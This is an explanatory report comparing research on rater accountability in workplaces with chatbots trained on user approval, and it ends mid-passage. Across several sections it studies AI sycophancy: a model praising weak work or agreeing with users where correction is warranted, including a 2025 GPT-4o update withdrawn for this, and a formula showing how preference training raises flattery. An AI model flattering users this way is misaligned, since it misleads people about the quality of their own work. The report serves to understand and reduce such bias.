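# When the evaluator is judged by the person it evaluates: rater accountability and AI trained on approval

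## The roles of evaluator, ratee and judge in AI training

Rater accountability is the extent to which someone who evaluates another person's work must answer for the evaluation. Organisational psychologists study it mostly in performance appraisal, where a supervisor grades an employee and then has to explain the grade, often to the employee. People now often ask AI chatbots to review their essays, code, plans and opinions, and some developers train the chatbots partly on how those same people react to the answers. This raises the question of whether such training shifts an AI's evaluations in the same direction as facing an employee shifts a supervisor's, and which arrangements would keep both kinds of evaluation honest.

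For example, a user who wants to start a meal-kit subscription asks a chatbot to review the business plan. The plan is weak because it assumes that every subscriber will renew and leaves out the cost of delivery. The chatbot writes its review, and the user rates it with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

The *rater* is the person or system that evaluates someone's work, conduct or claims. The *ratee* is the person whose work is evaluated, and the *judge* decides how good the evaluation was and so rewards or penalises the rater. Here the chatbot is the rater, and the user is both the ratee and the judge. An accurate review of a weak plan is therefore bad news for the person who judges the review.

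AI developers often call the people who compare chatbot replies "raters", which can be confusing. In the scheme above, those people are judges, because they assess the chatbot's own assessment.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. This objective differs from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on how OpenAI built its early model InstructGPT. A model that has only been pre-trained might respond to the meal-kit plan by writing another page of it.

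The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate example responses. OpenAI's dataset for this stage had about 13,000 prompts, with responses written by hired contractors. People's approval of the model's own writing first enters training through preference data, which are records of the response a person preferred out of two or more. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare.

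Developers then use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. In the common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the reward model gives responses A and B the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, and to about 88% if it scores two points higher. The score doesn't show why people preferred a response. If people picked one review of a business plan because it caught an error, and another because it was kind, both qualities raise the score, and the reward model can only use the pattern of choices to tell them apart.

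The last stage is preference training, which adjusts the language model toward responses that people prefer or that a reward model scores highly. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model served as the judge, and the contractors influenced the outcome only through their earlier choices.

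The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has many variants. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes others that learn from single responses labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", which is roughly like a thumbs-up on one review.

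Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code by machine. *PaperGym* (2026) calls such verifiable rewards the dominant method for training models to reason. But there is nothing to check a review of the meal-kit plan against, at least until the business has traded for a while, so the score has to be based on somebody's opinion.

In a commercial product, the user's opinion is rarely the only basis for reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists reward signals based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The developer chooses how to weight these signals, which shapes the resulting model and affects how much a user's vote on a review matters.

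### Who judges the review

InstructGPT is the standard example of paid annotators judging replies to strangers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them prompts that customers had typed into earlier models, and asked them to infer what each customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could get this wrong because they had not written the prompts. But a contractor reading two reviews of the meal-kit plan has no financial or personal interest in it, and is therefore an *outside judge*, a judge who is not the ratee and has no stake in the verdict.

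However, instructions to annotators can bring the ratee's wishes back in. When criteria conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and asked its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "what this customer would have liked" is guessing how the ratee would judge the response.

Anthropic had its crowdworkers play the user. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, in which a worker wrote a request, read two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers did not expect them to do much fact-checking. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee,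 Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) calls the worker's part a "simulated user role". The simulation is only partial, since the worker really did write the message, but the worker usually has no stake in the reply. Someone who makes up a meal-kit plan to fill a shift loses nothing when the reply criticizes it. Workers could ask for help with any text-based task, so some may have brought plans they cared about, which would make them more like ordinary users.

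The ratee fully becomes the judge only when real users vote on their own conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at Meta, in which users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to leave a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI likewise added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It began to withdraw the update three days after release because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

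One reason Han and colleagues give for using users as judges is that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. This seems right for many requests. Nobody knows better than the user whether a birthday poem was what they wanted. The reason is much weaker when the user asks for a review of their own plan, because a user who overlooked the cost of delivery is badly placed to tell whether the reviewer should have mentioned it.

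This third arrangement is the real counterpart of a supervisor who answers to the employee, and the crowdworker's role-play imitates it. The match is only partial, because many votes concern replies that don't evaluate anything of the user's, such as a recipe or a translation. Few users vote, too. About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart, so a small, self-selected group of ratees judges for everyone.

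In the fourth arrangement the judge is another AI, which applies a *rubric*, a set of written criteria for scoring a response. *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The AI judge gives each of m criteria a pass (1) or a fail (0), and the reward is the share of passes:

reward = (number of criteria passed) / m

A rubric for reviews of the meal-kit plan might have four criteria: the review questions the renewal assumption, notices the missing delivery cost, suggests a way to test demand, and stays courteous. A review that overlooks only the delivery cost scores 0.75. One that is courteous but meets no other criterion scores 0.25. Rubrics extend training to tasks with no single right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make training strongly dependent on the quality of the AI judge.

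It also matters who writes the criteria. If the writer replaced the line about delivery with "encourages the user", the score would again reflect the user's likely preference, even though the user has no part in judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same worry about rubrics built from values such as supportiveness and empathy.

### What it means to answer for a judgment

*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone who can reward or penalise it. Researchers often specify it by asking, as Tetlock and Mellers do in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. A supervisor usually answers to more than one audience. *The effects of the leader–member exchange relationship on rater accountability* (2017) identifies two, the ratee and the supervisor's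 own boss, and describes the ratee as having the greater interest in the result.

A *known audience* is one whose opinion the accountable person knows before judging. A user who introduces the meal-kit plan with "I'm really proud of this" becomes a known audience. People tend to shift toward views they know their audience holds.

Raters can be held accountable for two main things. Under *outcome accountability*, a rater may be rewarded or penalized for the verdict itself or for its consequences. Under *process accountability*, the rater is judged on how they reached the verdict. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that most real systems mix the two, in proportions that vary with the task.

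A thumbs vote looks like an odd kind of outcome accountability. In the debates about intelligence analysts that Tetlock and Mellers review, the outcome is whether a forecast came true. A user can vote on the verdict within seconds, long before anyone knows whether the meal kits sold. Rubrics can include process criteria, such as "checks the revenue figures against the stated assumptions", or outcome criteria, such as "concludes that the plan is not ready".

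*Leniency* is rating work higher than it deserves, and *conformity* is moving a stated judgment toward the audience's view. When a proud author submits a weak plan, both lead to inflated praise, and nobody could tell from the review alone which was at work. But if the plan is sound and its author writes that it is probably hopeless, a lenient reviewer calls it brilliant, while a conforming reviewer agrees that it is hopeless. An experiment that uses only proud authors can't distinguish leniency from conformity.

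*Sycophancy* is an AI's agreement with or praise of a user where correction or criticism is warranted. If the user correctly claims that the meal kits are cheaper than a rival's, agreeing is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same distinction with their term "inappropriate agreement". In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use a narrower measure, endorsement of a false belief that the user has signalled. This measure works well for a wrong sum in the plan but less well for the overall verdict, on which competent reviewers might differ.

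Some researchers include manner as well as content in their definition of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for conversations that have no right answer, with three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. By that measure, a review could list both faults in the meal-kit plan and still be somewhat sycophantic if its tone was gushing. The definition used above is stricter about substance and needs an independent standard for how good the plan is.

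### A person expects a reaction, a model has been changed by earlier ones

The word "sycophancy" implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, trace it to ancient Athens and observe that the historical idea, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human agent. They recommend plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't measure how people perceive the model's behaviour.

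The same difficulty affects accountability, which by definition involves expecting to answer to someone. A supervisor who softens a grade does so before meeting the employee, because they can picture the meeting. On a strict reading of the definition, a chatbot that expects nothing is not accountable to anyone, so the comparison with the supervisor fails.

The comparison may still hold, because training can produce the same behaviour in a different way. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version of preference training in which the old probability of a response is multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. The results are then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model starts out writing a candid review of a meal-kit plan 70% of the time and a flattering one 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering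 review higher by 1. With β = 1, the flattering share rises to about 54%, and with β = 2 it reaches about 76%. The formula has no term for wanting approval or foreseeing a vote, so the shift doesn't require a motive, though the formula doesn't rule one out.

The comparison therefore has to rest on the arrangement and the resulting judgments, and we should expect the two mechanisms to differ in some ways, including timing. A supervisor who learns that the employee will never see the grades can grade differently the same day. Telling a chatbot that nobody will vote on its review may alter the reply, as any change of prompt may, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer has to change the training to remove the ratee from the judge's role.

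The other difference is whose reaction counts. The supervisor answers to the employee being reviewed, whereas the chatbot that reviews the meal-kit plan was trained on how earlier users or annotators reacted to reviews of other plans. It can adjust to the present user only through associations it learned in training between cues in a conversation, such as a remark about being proud of the plan, and the kinds of reply that scored well.

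## What people do when they must answer to someone whose views they know

Someone who expects to justify a judgment can adjust it in advance, and how they adjust it depends on what they know about the audience. The psychologist Philip Tetlock explained this in *Accountability* (1985) with his *social contingency model*, which assumes that everyone has to answer to somebody for their conduct and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested the model in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), where they explained that it also assumes people save mental effort where they can.

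Suppose a consultant has to review the meal-kit plan and then discuss the review with the plan's author. If the consultant hasn't yet said anything about the plan and knows that the author loves it, the easiest course is to like it too. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic. People take the position their audience will obviously accept, and so avoid weighing the pros and cons.

A consultant who doesn't know what the author thinks can't take the shortcut. The author might ask why the review is so harsh about renewals, or why it missed the delivery cost, so the consultant has to prepare for both questions. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. But a consultant who praised the plan in writing last month would look weak by backing down now, and will probably put most of their effort into finding reasons the praise was right, which is called defensive bolstering.

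The model was meant to reconcile findings that seemed to conflict. Tetlock and colleagues cite research showing that negotiators who had to justify a deal to their own side found it harder to compromise, presumably because they wanted to look tough. In another experiment, decision makers with insecure jobs and a skeptical board put more resources into a failing policy. Yet other studies had found that accountable people considered the evidence more carefully. Under the model, these differences depend on what people knew about the audience and whether they had already committed themselves. The model also allows for mixed responses. For example, a person might guess an unknown audience's view, move toward that guess, and still prepare for objections.

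### An experiment with four audiences

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 students at the University of California about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They told one group that the answers were confidential and that researchers elsewhere would analyse them. The other three groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. One of these groups learned nothing about the partner's politics, another learned that the partner was consistently liberal, and the third learned that the partner was consistently conservative.

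The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before stating their attitudes, while others stated their attitudes first. All participants knew from the start whether they would have an audience. They rated each policy on seven-point scales running from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good, and the researchers converted the answers so that higher numbers meant more liberal attitudes.

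Two coders then scored the written thoughts for *integrative complexity*, which measures how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. This scale also runs from 1 to 7, and the score doesn't depend on which side the person takes. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that certain crimes deserve the death penalty but feared executing the innocent scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how the competing considerations fit together.

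| Expected audience | Attitude, thoughts listed first | Attitude, attitude stated first | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Complexity, attitude stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among participants who listed their thoughts first, the average attitude was 4.80 with no audience, about 5.5 with a liberal audience and about 4.4 with a conservative one. The 1.1-point gap between the two known audiences is large, given that participants had only a brief description of a stranger. They shifted less toward the conservative than toward the liberal. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the campus mood limited the shift toward the conservative, since participants wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

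Thinking was most complex when participants didn't know the partner's views and wrote their thoughts before committing themselves. These participants averaged 2.05 for complexity, against 1.56 for those with no audience. The difference is statistically significant, but 2.05 is well below 3, the score for openly recognising two sides of an issue, so the typical participant was qualifying a one-sided view.

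Tetlock and colleagues had considered that people facing a partner whose views they didn't know might simply move to the middle of the scale to avoid a sharp disagreement. The average attitude in this group was 4.68, barely closer to the midpoint of 4 than the 4.80 of participants with no audience. The average could hide some movement, because liberals and conservatives who both moved inward would partly cancel out, but the group's more complex thoughts suggest that participants were doing more than hedging.

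Stating an attitude first had the opposite effect on accountable participants. Their complexity scores fell to between 1.32 and 1.47, compared with 1.64 for people who stated an attitude first but had no audience. The researchers had predicted that private commitment alone would narrow people's thinking, but participants with no audience scored about the same in either order. Thinking narrowed only when people had both stated a position and had someone to defend it to. A reviewer who announces a verdict before writing the reasons for it is in much the same situation.

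### Why the shift required time to think

The table also contains a result that Tetlock and colleagues did not expect. Participants who stated their attitudes first hardly shifted toward their audience's view. They averaged 4.71 when answering to a liberal and 4.67 when answering to a conservative, although they knew the partner's politics as well as the others did. If people adopted an audience's view by reflex, they should have shifted whether or not they had had time to think.

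The researchers concluded that participants' attitudes shifted because, while preparing for the conversation, they tried to imagine how the partner saw each issue, which brought the partner's kind of argument to mind. The thoughts participants wrote down fit this explanation. When they expected to talk with a liberal, they listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, and when they expected to talk with a conservative, they listed 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers controlled for these thoughts, the shift in attitudes shrank but didn't disappear.

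On this account, conformity is closer to being persuaded by an imaginary opponent than to flattery. The evidence doesn't settle this, because people who had already decided to please the partner might have listed whatever thoughts justified doing so. The thoughts and attitudes came from the same people a few minutes apart, and statistical control can't establish which caused the other. Participants who scored high on social anxiety were no more likely to shift their attitudes than the rest, which counts against timidity as the explanation.

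It matters whether the person has really changed their mind. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. He added that people sometimes shift deliberately and sometimes without noticing. The 1989 experiment measured attitudes only once, so it can't show whether the shift lasted. If a reviewer is merely being tactful, a last-minute promise of confidentiality should be enough to bring back the candid view. But a reviewer who has spent an hour imagining the author's side of the argument may no longer have a different view, so the promise would have to come before the review starts.

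### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience:

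- whose views they don't know
- that is interested in accuracy
- that is reasonably well informed
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

They also favoured audiences that ask how people reached a judgment over those that care only about the verdict.

Most of these conditions remove an easier option. People can't copy a view they don't know, and they have nothing to defend if they haven't taken a position. A well-informed audience will see through a glib justification. Legitimacy instead keeps people willing to engage. According to a passage Beck quotes from the review, people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may assert their own views more vigorously or stop trying.

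The meal-kit plan's proud author has every right to ask for reasons but is otherwise a poor audience by these standards. The reviewer knows the author's opinion, and the author has overlooked the delivery cost and may want encouragement more than accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers worry about a similar arrangement in government, where intelligence agencies that reward analysts for satisfying policymakers may encourage "sycophantic attitude shifting" in support of politicians' mistaken views.

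Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that the useful ones are specialised and need careful design. But *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, reports many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. Both may be right, because an experimenter can easily make people accountable to a neutral stranger before they form an opinion, whereas few workplaces are set up that way.

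Some of the benefits of accountability extend beyond students. Accountable Governance, a research group at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who were held accountable recalled the information accurately and did not give undue weight to what they had read last.

People who know their audience's view don't always conform to it. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) first used a priming task to direct some participants toward getting along with others and some toward being accurate. They then gave participants a business decision and told them that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was in fact a poor one. Some participants also expected to explain their decision to that group member.

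Participants who had the accuracy goal and also expected to explain their decisions resisted the poor solution and made better decisions than everyone else. All the other groups conformed, so an accuracy goal without accountability was not enough. This is a little surprising, since someone who wants to be right and answers to nobody would seem to have the least reason to conform. Perhaps expecting to explain the decision made participants work out why the other person was wrong.

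The result gives some hope that people can evaluate honestly when they know their audience's views. But the experimenters gave participants the accuracy goal moments before the decision, and nothing in the situation discouraged them from following it. A supervisor who has to work with an employee every day has a lasting reason to put getting along ahead of accuracy. Developers who train a chatbot on users' votes likewise reward accuracy only as far as users recognise and value it.

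People can also conform in their choice of method. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had professional staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about ads. The staff judged 12 ads privately, looked at research data, and then predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether the staff expected to be accountable for their predictions.

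When held accountable, account managers and researchers, whose bosses tend to favour numbers, gave the research more weight, while creative staff, whose bosses tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Everyone had the same ads and the same task, so each group was apparently choosing the kind of reasoning its own superiors would respect. Brown warns that requiring such a mixed group to justify its judgments may make agreement harder.

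Accountability had some good effects at the agencies. Accountable staff paid close attention to the research and rightly relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative. However, accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. An evaluator who has found a justification that the boss will accept may feel surer of the verdict even if it is no better.

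### When more careful thinking makes a judgment worse

Accountability can also harm judgment when people don't know their audience's views and so have nothing to conform to. The clearest example is the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, demonstrated it with 160 undergraduates who predicted a student's grade average.

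Some participants read only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read that he was cheerful, that his friends considered him honest and that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of the people who rated each of these details beforehand had judged it useless for predicting grades. Half of the participants answered confidentially, and the other half expected a taped interview about how they had used the information. The researchers told everyone to predict an average grade, about 3.0, if they felt they had no useful information.

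Participants who saw only the study hours predicted grades about 0.6 points above 3.0 for the hard worker and about 0.6 below it for the idler. Adding the irrelevant details reduced this distance to 0.32 for people answering in confidence and to 0.11 for accountable people, so the accountable group had practically stopped using the study hours, the only relevant fact. A second scenario, about the likelihood that a therapy patient was a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

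Results from the other groups in the experiment rule out the obvious explanation that people who have to justify themselves play safe by staying near the middle. Accountable participants who had only the study hours were just as willing to make extreme predictions as anyone else. Accountable participants who also learned relevant facts, such as that the hard-working Robert enjoyed intellectual activities, made more extreme predictions than people whose answers were confidential (0.78 from the average, compared with 0.67).

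Accountable participants seem to have tried too hard. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness showed superficiality, which would count against academic success. Another took his occasional tennis as evidence of high energy. Their impressions of Robert scored higher for complexity, 2.10 against 1.50, and the participants with the most complex impressions made the most watered-down predictions. Controlling for complexity weakened the effect of accountability but didn't remove it, so overthinking is probably only part of the cause.

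Tetlock and Boettger raise a good objection to calling this an error. People don't volunteer irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so participants could reasonably assume that the researchers had included the detail about tennis for a reason. On this view, accountable participants used everything because they expected someone to ask about it. Participants were told that the information might not be useful, which weakens the objection a bit, but a person facing an interview might still hesitate to ignore most of what they had read.

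In real reviews the objection has less force, because the author decides what goes into the document and may well include padding. A consultant who carefully weighs the founder's enthusiasm, the attractive logo and the pleasant office may judge the plan more mildly even though it still leaves out the cost of delivery. Hiding the author's opinion wouldn't prevent this. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, which covers earlier attempts to reduce bias, describes the general limit of accountability, which helps only if people know about it before the task and only if their bias comes from neglecting relevant cues or not attending to how they decide. It therefore can't help someone who already uses too many cues.

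### From opinions to ratings of someone's work

Most of the evidence that people conform to a known audience comes from studies of attitudes, and applying it to a supervisor grading an employee is a considerable step. Opinions on capital punishment can't be checked against a correct answer, so Tetlock and colleagues could show that people moved toward a liberal partner's views, but not whether this made them more or less correct. For the same reason, nobody can detect leniency in a grade without an independent measure of the work.

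The partner in the attitude experiment also had nothing at stake. They might have disliked a participant's opinion of nuclear weapons, but they wouldn't have lost a promotion over it, and the two had no working relationship to protect. An employee who gets a poor grade may be hurt, argue or become difficult to manage. This suggests that the attitude studies understate the pressure on a supervisor. But the supervisor has watched the employee for months and may hold a firmer opinion than a student asked about tuition policy, so the pressure could have less effect on the grade.

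The attitude experiments also can't show how much of an inflated grade is due to kindness. A rater has both a reason to agree with the ratee and a reason to be kind, but participants who answer to a liberal partner have a view to agree with and no particular reason to be kind, so the experiments can measure only conformity.

Research on hiring comes somewhat closer, and its results are mixed. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* cites many studies in which people who expected to explain their decisions judged more accurately and with less bias, but also two by Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter in which accountable raters showed more age bias toward candidates. One explanation is that raters choose whatever they expect their audience to find defensible or desirable. That would extend Tetlock's model from opinions to evaluations of people. However, selectors normally answer to the employer, not to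 the applicants.

Tetlock himself told Beck that there is a big gap between the laboratory and the world, where people answer to several audiences at once and each side tries to influence the other. A supervisor who answers to both an employee and a boss is a small example. To study what such a supervisor does, researchers need work of known quality and a ratee who will be told the rating. Experiments on performance appraisal provide both.

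## How raters grade when they answer to the person graded

A supervisor may give a higher grade because they have to face the employee, or because they know how highly the employee rates the work. These two pressures tend to occur together in an office, where the employee has often filled in a self-assessment. Psychologists therefore had to use laboratory experiments to separate their effects.

### Facing the employee and knowing their opinion

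In *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, Klimoski and Inks (1990) had participants act as supervisors and rate a subordinate. Some expected to discuss the rating with the subordinate face to face, some to give feedback only in writing, and some didn't expect to answer for it. Participants also saw a favourable self-appraisal by the subordinate, an unfavourable one, or none.

In *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, Fredholm (1998) reports that participants who expected a face-to-face meeting rated the subordinate significantly higher than those who answered to nobody. Ratings were highest among participants who had read a favourable self-appraisal and lowest among those who had read an unfavourable one. The low ratings suggest that kindness alone doesn't explain the results, since a kind supervisor would be unlikely to mark someone down for a modest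 self-appraisal.

Later experimenters borrowed the set-up, and *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance* (Shore, Tashchian and Forrester, 2015) describes a typical version. The researchers tell participants that another student has looked up the catalogue numbers and prices of 40 items and worked out a sale price for each, at 15% off. Participants mark the work with an answer key and then rate it from 1 (extremely poor) to 9 (extremely good). The other student doesn't exist, so the researchers can decide how good the work is, and here they put five errors in the good work and 12 in the poor work.

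In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), Ted Shore and Armen Tashchian had business students rate a subordinate's work on a clerical task. Some students saw the subordinate's self-rating, some expected to give the subordinate feedback, some did both, and some did neither. When the work was moderately poor, seeing the self-rating and expecting to give feedback each raised the ratings, and the two together produced the highest ratings. In a second study, in which the work was very good, the results were not significant.

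The self-rating therefore affected people who had no awkward conversation ahead of them. They may have treated it as information. For example, someone who counted a dozen errors might take a confident self-rating as a hint that the task was harder than it looked.

In real workplaces, the employee's opinion will usually push a grade upward. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis, found that people in Western samples rated their own performance about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. Across all samples, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.22. Supervisors who read a self-assessment before grading will often see an opinion they wouldn't have reached on their own, and it will more often be too generous than too harsh.

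### Why poor work gains more than good work

Fredholm describes an experiment from the 1970s in which Fisher found the same contrast between poor and good work as in the 2007 experiment. Supervisors who had to answer to their subordinates were lenient about poor performance but did not distort their ratings of good performance. This makes sense if raters are trying to avoid confrontation, since honest praise rarely causes it.

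Raters who answer to the person graded raise some grades more than others, which does more damage than raising everyone's equally. Suppose a careless worker deserves a 4 and a careful one deserves a 7. If a supervisor adds one point to both, readers still see a three-point gap. If only the careless worker gets the extra point, the gap shrinks to two, and the worker who most needed to hear about their errors hears less about them.

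High self-assessments may fail to raise ratings of very good work because those ratings are already near the top of the scale, but that can't explain why modest self-assessments don't lower ratings of good work. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), an earlier experiment by Shore and Tashchian, 261 students saw either a high or a low self-assessment. The self-assessments affected ratings of poor work but not of good work, although the scale left plenty of room to mark a modest worker down. Shore and Tashchian conclude that raters are more motivated to please the ratee than merely to adopt the ratee's view, which in this report's terms is leniency more than conformity.

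This may also account for the low grades that Klimoski and Inks's participants gave to self-critical subordinates. A supervisor has little reason to inflate the grade of someone who already admits the work was weak, since that person won't be disappointed and probably won't argue. The low grades could partly reflect the supervisor's own uninflated judgment, not just conformity to the subordinate's low opinion.

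Raters will mark good work down when someone else has rated it low. In the 2015 experiment by Shore and colleagues, 120 students rated a subordinate's work after learning how one or three of the subordinate's co-workers had rated it. For poor work, the students' average rating was 3.47 when the co-workers' ratings were low and 5.00 when they were high. For good work, the averages were 4.64 and 6.80. A worker with five errors and low co-worker ratings therefore scored below one with 12 errors and high co-worker ratings, even though the students had the answer key in front of them.

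Shore and colleagues describe these results as both inflation and deflation. The experiment can't quite support that, because no group rated the work without seeing a co-worker's opinion, so the baseline is unknown. It does show that a third party's opinion can move ratings of good work by about two points. One co-worker had about as much influence as three, which is odd if participants were weighing evidence.

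In the 2002 experiment, objective information about norms influenced ratings more than the self-assessment did, so a ratee's opinion seems to matter less when the rater has a firm standard for comparison. *Effects of Sex on Raters' Accountability* (2003) found that a high self-assessment raised the ratings of 130 students regardless of the sex of the rater or the ratee.

All these participants were students grading strangers on an unimportant task. They were probably less afraid of a bad reaction as a result. They may also have relied more on the self-rating, because students who have never supervised anyone don't know how many errors are normal.

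### When having to justify a grade makes it more accurate

The trouble in these experiments seems to come from whom the raters answer to, not from having to explain their ratings. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) showed 247 students videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates at work, over two sessions. They set each subordinate's true performance by varying the mix of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter rated more accurately than students who didn't. According to Fredholm, the students who had to justify their ratings also paid more attention and took more and better notes.

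However, Mero and Motowidlo told one group that the subordinates' earlier ratings had been too low. In this group, accountable students gave higher ratings than unaccountable ones. Having to justify a rating made people careful when they didn't know what the audience wanted and generous when they thought they did, as the social contingency model predicts. But when students heard that women had received lower ratings than men, accountability made no difference, apparently because it would have been hard to justify raising only the women's scores.

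Most supervisors can't avoid answering to the employee they rate, but they may be able to answer to someone neutral as well. Fredholm tested this by having female psychology students watch and rate a 15-minute lecture by a teaching assistant. All of them expected to meet the assistant about a week later to discuss their ratings. Some learned that a faculty member would also review the ratings, and others learned that they would have to explain their ratings to the faculty member in person. A panel of 12 graduate students had already rated the lecture to provide a standard for comparison.

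Participants who were held more accountable to the faculty member gave ratings closer in overall level to the panel's and remembered more accurately what the assistant had done. Participants were more lenient when they thought the ratings would be used for administrative decisions than when they thought the ratings would only help the assistant improve.

Having raters also answer to a boss is only useful if they don't know what the boss thinks. Otherwise, they may grade to suit the boss instead of the person being graded. Fredholm cites an experiment by Corrigan in which raters became less accurate when they had to answer to a supervisor who they knew considered the subordinate "poor and ineffective".

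One experiment suggests that answering to the ratee may make ratings more accurate, even when the ratee has power over the rater. In *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates' ratings of their supervisors' performance*, Doyle and Goffin (2018) had subordinates rate their supervisors. Some raters were anonymous, some knew that the supervisor would learn who had rated them, and some had to answer to a consultant. Both groups of accountable raters were generally more accurate than the anonymous ones.

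When named raters grade more accurately than anonymous ones, the most likely reason is effort. Anonymous raters can be honest without fear, but they also face no consequences for ticking boxes without paying attention. Named raters may watch more closely, and their grades will be more accurate if carelessness reduces accuracy more than politeness does.

The evidence is fairly thin, though, and not all of Doyle and Goffin's results were significant. Doyle's thesis, *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, had 150 people rate videos of four trainers. It compared anonymity with two kinds of accountability, one meant to encourage appeasement and the other accuracy. The significant gain was for the accuracy version over anonymity, on a measure called differential elevation, which captures how well a rater distinguishes better performers from worse ones overall. Adding a point to everybody's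 score would not change a rater's result on that measure. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt that anonymity produces honest grades, but a weaker reason to think that facing the ratee does.

### What managers say in private

Students who rate a subordinate in a laboratory don't have to work with that person afterwards. For a doctoral dissertation, *Performance Appraisal in Context*, Padgett (1988) recruited 124 managers at a large American university, from departments as different as grounds maintenance and the library. Each manager talked informally with Padgett for about half an hour and then rated one employee on the university's own form, for research purposes only. Padgett compared this private rating with the official one the same manager had already put in the employee's file. The final sample was 115, after dropouts and the exclusion of managers who thought the employee's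 performance had changed between the two ratings.

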